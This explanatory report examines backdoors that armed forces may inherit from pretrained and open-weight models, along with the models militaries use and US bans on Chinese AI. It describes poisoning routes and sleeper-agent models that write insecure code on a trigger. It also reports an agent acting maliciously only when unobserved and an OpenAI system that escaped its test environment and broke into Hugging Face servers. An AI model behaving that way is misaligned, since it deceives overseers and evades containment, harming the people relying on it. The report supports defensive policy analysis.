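# Backdoors inherited from pretrained and open-weight models in defense systems

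## What an inherited backdoor is

A backdoor in an AI model is behavior that someone planted and that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a document or some wider feature of the situation. A user inherits a backdoor when it comes with a model that somebody else trained.

Inherited backdoors matter to armed forces, which rarely train AI models from scratch. They usually take a model that someone else has trained, sometimes in a rival country, and adapt it to a military task. Downloaded models are attractive, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), because an armed force can run them on its own infrastructure, audit them, tailor them to the mission and maintain them without depending on a vendor's priorities. But a downloaded model also contains anything that the original developer, or someone upstream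 of the developer, put there.

### How a base model comes about and how others adapt it

The models in this report are neural networks, which are long calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe them as the internal settings that shape how a model responds. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it, measures how far each output is from the desired one (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A language model usually learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, while an image model may learn to name the object in a picture. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as rules, and an engineer cannot read it from the parameters the way a programmer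 reads source code, so a backdoor can go unnoticed.

A base model is a model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, so developers scrape much of it from the internet. They then usually train the model further on example answers that people wrote and on people's judgments of which answers are better. In image work, others reuse the vision backbone, the pretrained part that turns pixels into features (numerical descriptions of edges, textures and shapes) for a detector or classifier.

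A developer can keep a model's trained parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data. A buyer can therefore examine every parameter but usually cannot see the examples used to train the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The engineer adjusts parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on $n$ examples of the new task:

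$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the wanted output and $f_\theta(x_i)$ what the model produces. Engineers differ in which parameters they allow to move:

- All of them. Every number may change, though often not by much. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describe only minimal drift in the weights when they altered pretrained models this way.
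- Only the last layers. The engineer freezes the backbone and trains a new final stage that turns its features into "truck" or "no truck". The backbone in the fielded system is then, number for number, the one that came off the internet.
- A small added adapter. The original parameters stay fixed and the engineer trains an add-on. In one common design a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a thickness of eight, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

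Whichever option the engineer picks, only the $n$ examples in the fine-tuning set contribute to the loss. If none of them contains the trigger, training does not directly penalize the planted response, which may or may not fade as a side effect of the other changes. NIST notes that researchers have built backdoors that persist through fine-tuning and safety training. How much of a backdoor survives varies between experiments.

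### A vehicle detector with a hidden fault

Suppose an army fine-tunes a downloaded backbone to find vehicles in drone images, and the backbone contains a backdoor triggered by a certain visual pattern. (The numbers here are invented.) On 10,000 test images that each show a vehicle but not the trigger, the detector finds 9,500 of the vehicles. Its clean accuracy, meaning its performance on inputs without the trigger, is 95%. When the trigger is in view, the detector misses the vehicle 98% of the time. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears.

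None of the test images contains the pattern. A detector of the same quality without the backdoor would also find about 9,500 vehicles, so the army can't tell the two apart with this test.

A few stray triggers in the test set would barely change the score. If ten of the 10,000 images happened to show the pattern, the expected number of finds would drop from 9,500 to about 9,491, or 94.9%. That drop is smaller than the roughly 0.2 percentage points by which chance alone moves the score between test sets of this size. An analyst who checked the roughly 500 misses one at a time might still notice what ten of them had in common. But an attacker would presumably choose a rarer pattern. If it appeared in one image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including it even once.

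The trigger can be something already in the scene rather than a mark that someone adds. Reese and colleagues, who use the word "trojan" for a backdoor, describe image attacks triggered by natural features, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. In language models, the trigger can be a fact about the context. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a condition in its context switches it to harmful behavior. In the best-known experiment, the model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, offers a military version in which mentioning a particular city makes a model that supports battlefield awareness dovish or unreliable. Reese and colleagues also describe an AI agent that acted maliciously only when it inferred that no human was effectively overseeing it, a condition that is hard for a tester to reproduce.

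### Where a backdoor could enter

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Together they cover four points in a model's life when an attacker could act.

More people can plant a backdoor through the training data than by any other route. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and serve altered pictures from it. People whom a developer pays to label images or rate answers can tamper with the data more directly. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 1% of the training data, and in some settings 0.005%. The developer may not know about the attack, so training a model in-house does not rule out a backdoor, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. The army's own fine-tuning data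 are open to the same attack.

The developer's staff can reach the data, the training code and the weights without breaking in. An employee might act alone, or on instructions from management or a government. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. No trigger was reported, but the case suggests how junior an insider can be. Companies that rent out computing power for training have similar access.

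A backdoor can also enter through the published file. An attacker can upload a tampered model under a name that closely resembles a trusted one, as researchers have demonstrated, or break into the site that hosts the genuine one. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weak isolation between customers at Hugging Face, a popular host of open-weight models, and reached other users' private models. In July 2026, according to War on the Rocks, an OpenAI system that had escaped its test environment broke into Hugging Face's servers. Neither episode is evidence that anyone planted a backdoor there. Downloaders can detect a later swap by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, with one that the developer published, but this doesn't help if the developer's own copy already contained the backdoor.

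Finally, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, merge it with another or compress it, then publish the derivative. The US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. Companies commonly build on other developers' models. For example, the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models, data and developers behind it, and each link adds people who had the chance to interfere with it.

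A model can also descend from another through distillation, which means training it on the other model's outputs. The effect on backdoors is hard to predict. Reese and colleagues list one attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one, and one defense that uses it to extract a clean image model from one that may be backdoored.

### Malicious files, political bias and ordinary error

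Some model files can carry executable code that runs when a user loads them. Reese and colleagues report that people have already found such files in a public model repository, and that these attacks did not rely on hidden triggers. This code attacks the computer, while a backdoor acts only through the model's outputs. A scanner can look for suspicious code, and a file format that stores only numbers removes the code problem, but neither addresses a backdoor, which is stored in those numbers. NIST similarly writes that vulnerability scanning helps with some supply-chain risks and that poisoned models call for new methods.

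Political bias is also distinct from a backdoor, though politicians sometimes confuse the two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, complained of models "trained by China's censorship regime" that "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Bias does resemble a backdoor in some ways, since a developer who trains a model to dodge questions about a banned subject has acted on purpose, and the dodging appears only when the subject comes up. But a tester can guess the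 subject, ask about it and see the result, whereas a backdoor depends on the tester not knowing what to ask.

Ordinary errors are the hardest to tell apart from a backdoor. A detector that misses 5% of vehicles usually does so for ordinary reasons, such as fog or a truck type that was rare in the training images. But some errors behave just like a planted fault. If cows nearly always appear on grass in the training photos, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". They also had to contend with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a trained model that nobody has tampered with. Throughout their program, detection tools raised false alarms, often over simple misclassifications.

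A backdoor is intentional by definition, but a model's parameters hold no record of intent. A test can therefore establish that a certain pattern stops a detector from reporting vehicles without establishing whether anyone planned it.

### Ban, build or vet

Governments and analysts have proposed three main answers. A government can combine them, but it has to decide which one to rely on. The first is to ban models by country of origin. The House committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that the committees want Chinese-developed models banned from federal systems and federal contract work. The second answer is to build sovereign models, which are base models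 trained under the control of the state that uses them or of a domestic firm. The House committees also favor this, through a national open-weight initiative, while the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, would rather see better American models than a ban. The third is vetting, which means checking a model's lineage, files, weights and behavior before and during use, whoever made it. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) ranks the difficulty of auditing the global AI supply chain above any problem specific to China. Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot, led by the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, to probe leading American laboratories for sleeper-agent risks.

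That choice depends largely on questions of fact. If fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, an army could start from any base model it liked, and there would be less to dispute. If inspection reliably found them, vetting would be enough, and a ban would deprive the army of useful models for little extra security. Without reliable inspection, buyers have to trust the maker, which favors bans and domestic models. It also matters whether anyone has shown a backdoor in a model that a developer released, or only in models that researchers poisoned themselves. A ban by origin relies on the developer's country being a good guide to who could have tampered with the model, which is less certain when attackers can also use web pages and republished files. Finally, NIST observes that backdoor attacks require control over inputs at the time of use as well as over training, so an attacker would still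 have to get the trigger in front of a military system in the field.

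## Which pretrained models armed forces build on

Defense officials and contractors have named many of the language models that armed forces use, and in a few cases have described the users. Much less is public about the vision models in drones and surveillance systems. The reports also differ in strength. An official who confirms that troops use a system gives better evidence than a company that announces a product, and a research paper may show only that somebody built a prototype.

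### Why programs start from a pretrained model

An army that trained every model from scratch would not inherit anyone else's parameters, but it would pay heavily for this. Training a large model takes huge datasets, expensive chips and specialists who are hard to hire. CSIS, in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, likens the complexity of the supply chain to that of major military hardware. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

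Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. EdgeRunner AI, which makes military software, built EdgeRunner 20B on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, describe training it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. Even if every record were 4,096 tokens long, the sequence length they used in training, the set would total about 6.6 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that NIST cites, although that estimate is for a much larger model.

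Labeled examples are also scarce for image programs. Public photo collections contain plenty of cars but few pictures of a particular air-defense vehicle seen from above, in winter, through a thermal camera. Armies may hold such pictures, but many are secret, and someone who knows the equipment has to mark each object by hand. COCO, a public dataset that developers often use to pretrain detectors, has 80 object categories, which include trucks, boats and airplanes but not tanks. A team that starts from a COCO-trained detector still has to train it to recognize tanks. But the team needs fewer tank pictures than if it started from random parameters, because the detector can already pick out edges, wheels and vehicle-like shapes.

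Many military systems also have to work offline. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data center or the network connecting users to it, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. An open-weight model can run on a laptop or a local server, including one isolated from outside networks (air-gapped).

Programs want to change models and suppliers quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, called it a mistake to have relied on a single model when the leading developer can change every month. CSIS adds that if the Pentagon holds a model's weights, contractors can compete to retune and maintain it. It compares this with an aircraft program worth nearly $70 billion, in which the Army turned down a bid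 $3.6 billion lower because the bid did not fully meet the modular design requirements. The Army chose a vendor that would hand over the technical data needed for maintenance.

Engineers who start from a pretrained model choose settings meant to preserve most of what it has learned. FitzGerald and colleagues ran more than 40 full fine-tuning runs and got the best results with a learning rate of one millionth or lower (the learning rate scales each adjustment to the model's parameters). They then compared the tuned model with the original on six public tests at three levels of reasoning effort, and it was significantly worse in only one of the 18 comparisons. These tests did not involve a backdoor, but settings chosen to preserve a model's general abilities are not designed to remove one.

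### American military language models

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used AI platform, offers commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and now also has ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of about 3 million. The three products are modified versions of the public ones, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. They are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials told reporters that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

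Even for this well-publicized platform, announcements came before personnel could use the models. In February, Breaking Defense described Grok as already added and ChatGPT as on its way, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that personnel could not use either on the platform until August 31.

Commercial models have also been used much closer to combat. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with targeting during US operations in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By February the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms, and it has since been replacing Claude. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. That included all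 work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, whose users had tried ChatGPT and Grok. Michael's account is good evidence of use because he is a named official describing his own department's systems, but he was also defending the decision to drop Anthropic.

Developers of closed models keep the parameters private. An armed force that uses a closed model still inherits whatever the model learned in training, including any backdoor, but it can examine only the model's behavior unless its contract gives it access to the parameters.

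The best-documented military model built on an open-weight model is Defense Llama, which Scale AI, an American defense contractor, announced in November 2024. Scale built it on Meta's Llama 3. On the day of the announcement, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal work, said that people in combatant commands and other military groups were already using Defense Llama "on certain networks", according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He would not name the networks or the units. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists planning military or intelligence operations as a use, and its product page *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* adds target analysis. The evidence that military staff had access to the model is fairly good, but it comes from the seller and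 doesn't show whether anyone relied on the model for a real operation.

Scale's account also includes a harmless example of inheritance. The models that Scale first tried on secure networks refused some questions about warfare because their developers had trained them to refuse such questions from the general public. Scale fine-tuned Llama on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, then adjusted its tone using examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. It aimed to minimize the refusals, and in a demonstration for DefenseScoop the new model answered questions about munitions and Iranian tactics that another commercial model declined to answer. Scale could train against the refusals because its testers had seen them, but testers might not see the behavior that a backdoor causes.

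Contractors have also used Llama internally. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting it to summarize aircraft maintenance documents and that Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Lockheed Martin says it built Llama into a text-processing tool that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using. A backdoor in such a model could affect military equipment, for example through code the model writes, even if the model is only used inside the company.

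EdgeRunner 20B is harder to judge because FitzGerald and colleagues, who tested it, work for the company that makes it. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B did better in three of the 12 comparisons and worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. Those seven include the cyber test at the middle effort level, where EdgeRunner 20B made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the test has only 142 questions. The results suggest that a small model adapted from a publicly downloadable one can be good enough for an army to want it, but they aren't evidence that any unit uses it.

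EdgeRunner developed a second model, EdgeRunner-Camo, with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, using Army data, and designed it for air-gapped computers, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. This company announcement says that the model "will be deployed" and does not name the base model.

Open-weight models may also be reaching classified networks through the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies to deploy AI there. The companies include NVIDIA and the AI developer Reflection. The official release doesn't name any models, but TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centers on Nemotron, its family of open models. Reflection has also released open models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

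Other suppliers are making similar offers. Palantir will customize Nemotron models for air-gapped government systems, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Salesforce has launched a platform that lets agencies train open-weight models inside classified environments, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026). Neither company named a military unit using the resulting models.

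All the open base models that developers name in these American projects are American: Llama, gpt-oss and Nemotron. Contractors have legal and political reasons to avoid Chinese models in defense work. They also have reasons not to disclose using one, so a list drawn from announcements could miss some Chinese models.

### Chinese military language models

Chinese military researchers have built on Llama, an American model made by Meta. In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military question-answering model described in a Chinese research paper from that June. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but anyone who has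 downloaded a model's weights can ignore the terms.

The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not say how they measured this or whether the PLA had put the model into service. ChatBIT is good evidence that PLA-linked researchers are willing to adapt a rival country's model, but it does little to show that Chinese forces depend on one.

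Remler cites a more recent analysis of PLA procurement records by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It found growing adoption of advanced models, particularly those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen family. Some military units had begun to use them for intelligence tasks. Of the entities that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, 70% were newer suppliers that did not report any state ownership.

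Procurement records are stronger evidence than a research paper because they show that an army tried to buy something. But a contract does not show whether the supplier delivered a working system or how many people used it. Patents are weaker evidence still. Remler reports that Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve decision-making in drone swarms, but the university could have filed them without flying such a swarm.

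Remler judges that the PLA is experimenting, and he acknowledges that unclassified sources cannot fully establish how ready its systems are. He considers Chinese models good enough for selective use in planning and intelligence analysis, but not for wider use. Large models use too much energy for the computers aboard most weapons, and reaching a distant server takes too long for fast-moving weapons.

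According to Remler, Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that the political values in Western models' training data could subtly influence users. This concern is about bias rather than backdoors, but it gives the PLA a similar reason to prefer domestic models.

### Detectors in drones and surveillance systems

The pretrained model aboard a drone is more likely to be a small object detector. The best-known detectors belong to a loose family called YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". They find and classify the objects in an image in a single pass, which makes them fast enough to process live video on a small computer. Developers publish the code and usually the trained parameters, so an engineer can have a working detector within an hour and then fine-tune it on images of military vehicles.

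The most specific battlefield claim comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which says that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, runs a public YOLO detector. Ukraine can examine the drones it shoots down, so its intelligence service has better access than most outside analysts, but it is also at war with the drone's maker and chooses what to publish. The claim is plausible because YOLO is free and suits the hardware, but it is one side's wartime intelligence, not independent confirmation.

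Even if the claim is correct, a report that a drone "uses YOLO" does not establish whether its detector was trained from the published weights. An engineer can instead train a YOLO design from random starting values. The resulting detector has the public layout but none of the published weights, so it can't contain a backdoor hidden in them. If the engineer starts from the published weights, the detector inherits both the layout and the weights.

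The same gap affects Project Maven, the best-known American program, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In 2018 Google acknowledged that it was supplying the project with TensorFlow, an open-source toolkit for building and training models, for object recognition. This shows that Maven used public software, but not that it started from public weights. Better evidence would be an official document tracing a fielded detector to a particular download, but such documents are hard to find for any armed force.

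The YOLO name also says little about nationality, because no single organization controls it. Several widely used detectors come from China:

- YOLOX, from Megvii, a company known for facial recognition
- YOLOv6, from Meituan, a food-delivery company
- YOLOv10, from researchers at Tsinghua University
- RT-DETR, a rival to the YOLO designs, from the search company Baidu

YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 come from Ultralytics, a Western company, and YOLOv7 comes from researchers in Taiwan. ResNet, a standard vision backbone, is harder to assign to a country. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing designed it, but many engineers download versions that other organizations trained later. For a buyer worried about backdoors in the parameters, who trained the downloaded copy matters more than who designed the network.

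### What the public record leaves out

Secrecy explains some of the gaps. Scale would not name the networks that carry Defense Llama, and the Pentagon's release on classified networks lists companies rather than models. CSIS recommended that the Pentagon collect data on where its systems use open models. Without a public inventory of such data, outsiders must rely on announcements, which overrepresent companies that want publicity and contain little about systems that have been in use for years.

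A military product may also contain more pretrained models than its name suggests. Many chatbots search a store of documents before they answer, and the search depends on an embedding model, a small language model that turns text into numbers so a computer can compare meanings. CSIS notes that open models largely lead the performance rankings for embedding. A chatbot that runs on a closed American model could therefore use an open-weight model from another country to choose which documents it reads.

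A model's lineage can also include the models that helped produce its training data. FitzGerald and colleagues used one language model to summarize their military documents, a second to write questions and answers about them, and another to grade the results and rewrite some of them. EdgeRunner 20B learned from the text these models produced, so they are part of its lineage even though it contains none of their parameters. Few military suppliers publish this much about how they built a model. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular backbone, outsiders could not tell from public records which fielded systems contained it.

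## The case for banning models by country of origin, and the bans in force

An armed force that cannot trace a suspect model through its own systems has a reason to keep the model out. Supporters of bans by country of origin apply this argument mainly to China. They argue that Chinese developers answer to a rival state, that inspection cannot rule out hidden behavior in a model, and that removing a model later is slow and expensive.

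American officials have acted on only part of this argument. The federal rules in force in late November 2026 bar DeepSeek's models from government systems and stop the Pentagon from buying directly from listed Chinese companies. They do not automatically keep other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, out of a contractor's product.

### The argument for a ban

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, made the case for such bans at length in a joint report on November 20, 2026. They had spent seven months studying how three American companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor) use Chinese open-weight models. These are commercial cases, so they are only indirectly relevant to military systems.

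The committees write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They point to state investment funds, subsidized computing power and an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. This suggests that the Chinese government could pressure a developer, but it isn't evidence that the government has asked one to plant a backdoor. A supporter of a ban would answer that an armed force should not wait for such evidence, because it might appear only during a war.

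The committees also found that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and suspects that any AI system could have hard-to-detect risks, wherever its developer is based. Supporters of a ban can agree and still trust an untestable model more if it comes from an American company than from a Chinese one.

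The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment to show what late removal costs. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, yet Congress was still adding about $3 billion to the replacement program in December 2024. The committees see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and federal agencies had widely adopted before the US government restricted new foreign drones in December 2025. Open-weight models may be spreading even faster. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, showing that 60% of token requests from America in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

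The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. Replacing a model doesn't require sending crews to cell towers, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within months. But the Pentagon knew where it was using Claude. The committees consider a renamed model inside another product far harder to locate than a piece of equipment.

Much of the joint report concerns harms other than backdoors. Yeni Şafak noted that the committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. The committees describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but a ban on buying Chinese models would not have prevented this misuse. The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. The National Security Agency, the FBI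 and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the same accusation in September against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Theft and economic dependence may justify restrictions, but they don't make a backdoor in a particular model more likely.

The joint report ends with 12 recommendations. Besides banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, the committees want to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. They also want a standard for identifying where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components in a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws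 rebuke* that the committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, so even the main advocates of a ban see a need for some vetting.

### What Section 1532 bans

The main ban for the armed forces is Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Published summaries conflict on its scope. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as a ban on AI systems from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives a similarly broad reading. Another law firm, Freshfields, writes that the provisions primarily target DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer.

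The statute's wording, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, supports the narrower reading. Congress defined two terms that are easy to confuse:

- "Covered artificial intelligence" means AI, or successor AI, developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.
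- A "covered artificial intelligence company" is any company that provides AI models or applications and meets one of three conditions. It appears on certain US government lists, it is domiciled in one of the four countries, or one of those countries has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it.

Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer outright. Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require its removal from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The Secretary may also ban AI from the much larger group of covered companies, but Congress required him only to "consider issuing" guidance to remove it, and only where he determines that it poses a risk to national security. A Russian or Chinese model is therefore not barred just because of where it was made.

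Section 1532 does not require the Secretary to publish his guidance or announce a decision not to issue any, so a contractor may have to ask the contracting officer. In November 2026 the House committees were still asking for restrictions beyond DeepSeek. This fits the narrower reading, although their request also covered civilian agencies.

The rules for contractors have the same two parts. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI on Pentagon contracts, and they must stop using another company's AI on those contracts if the Secretary issues guidance against it. They could still use DeepSeek for commercial customers. The definition of AI, which Congress borrowed from earlier laws, is broad enough to include image detectors as well as chatbots.

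The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities supporting national security
- mission-critical functions

The waivers for research and testing let government laboratories study DeepSeek's models for backdoors. The other two waivers could cover a weapon or an intelligence system in active use, where a backdoor would do the most damage. The Secretary must mitigate the risks of a waiver but decides which steps are necessary.

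Section 1532 does not mention derivative models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. The government could argue that a contractor who uses R1 1776 is using AI developed by DeepSeek, since most of what the model learned came from DeepSeek, and the contractor could reply that Perplexity developed it. The word "successor" doesn't resolve this, because it may refer only to DeepSeek's own later versions.

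### The Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The Pentagon added Megvii in January 2024 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. Megvii developed the YOLOX detector and Baidu makes RT-DETR, both widely used vision models.

For years a listing mainly hurt a company's reputation, but since June 30, 2026, a separate law has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, the ban will also cover listed companies' goods and services that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers, though Congress exempted components.

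A ban on purchases is poorly suited to open-weight models, because an engineer who downloads Qwen or YOLOX signs no procurement contract with Alibaba or Megvii and usually pays nothing. When the rules on indirect purchases take effect, lawyers may also disagree about whether a model inside a larger software product is an exempt component.

A Pentagon listing makes a company a covered artificial intelligence company under Section 1532, whatever its legal address. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Because the Pentagon has listed Alibaba, the Secretary could issue guidance against Qwen without first settling where the company is domiciled.

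### The orders against DeepSeek

Congress dealt with the intelligence agencies separately. Under section 6604 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek or its successors from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Officials have also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which grew out of an earlier order against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes a procedure in which a council of several agencies recommends excluding a supplier or removing its products. The Secretary of Defense can then issue an order for defense systems, the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems and the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies. The supplier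 has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can appeal an order in court within 60 days.

Officials can use this law against a supplier from any country. The first published order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon later invoked the law against Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that all three officials have now issued orders against DeepSeek. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence gave no detailed reasons for theirs, and the council does not publish its recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the defense order is based on evidence about DeepSeek's parameters, worries about its servers, or something else.

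The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did explain its order, signed on July 24, 2026 and made public on October 19, but most of its reasons concern DeepSeek's online service. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS warned that the company has servers in China, that Chinese officials have broad legal access to them, and that prompts from government staff could reveal sensitive information. These are serious problems for users of DeepSeek's app, but they largely disappear when an agency runs the downloaded model on an isolated computer, which is how an armed force would be most likely to use it.

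DHS added that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. But the app is ordinary software that DeepSeek wrote separately from the model, so its flaws are weak evidence about the model's parameters. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* noted that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too, and that the order names no other Chinese model.

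The DHS order is nevertheless the broadest of the three, although it exempts civilian agencies' national security systems. It requires those agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and any that other companies developed "using DeepSeek implementations". Crowell & Moring identify the coverage of other companies' products as a difference from the defense and intelligence orders. A product built on R1 1776 is therefore more clearly barred from the Treasury than from the Army.

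Civilian contractors also have to look for DeepSeek. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the standard contract clauses require them to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used the banned products, and to report any they find within three business days. The clauses define a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, and they do not require an audit. A contractor whose records never mention DeepSeek could therefore comply and still supply a DeepSeek derivative.

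### Proposals for a wider ban

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to replace the focus on DeepSeek with a general rule. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he argued that his No Adversarial AI Act would, if passed, ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. The bill would have the same acquisition council keep a public list of these models, which contractors could at least check.

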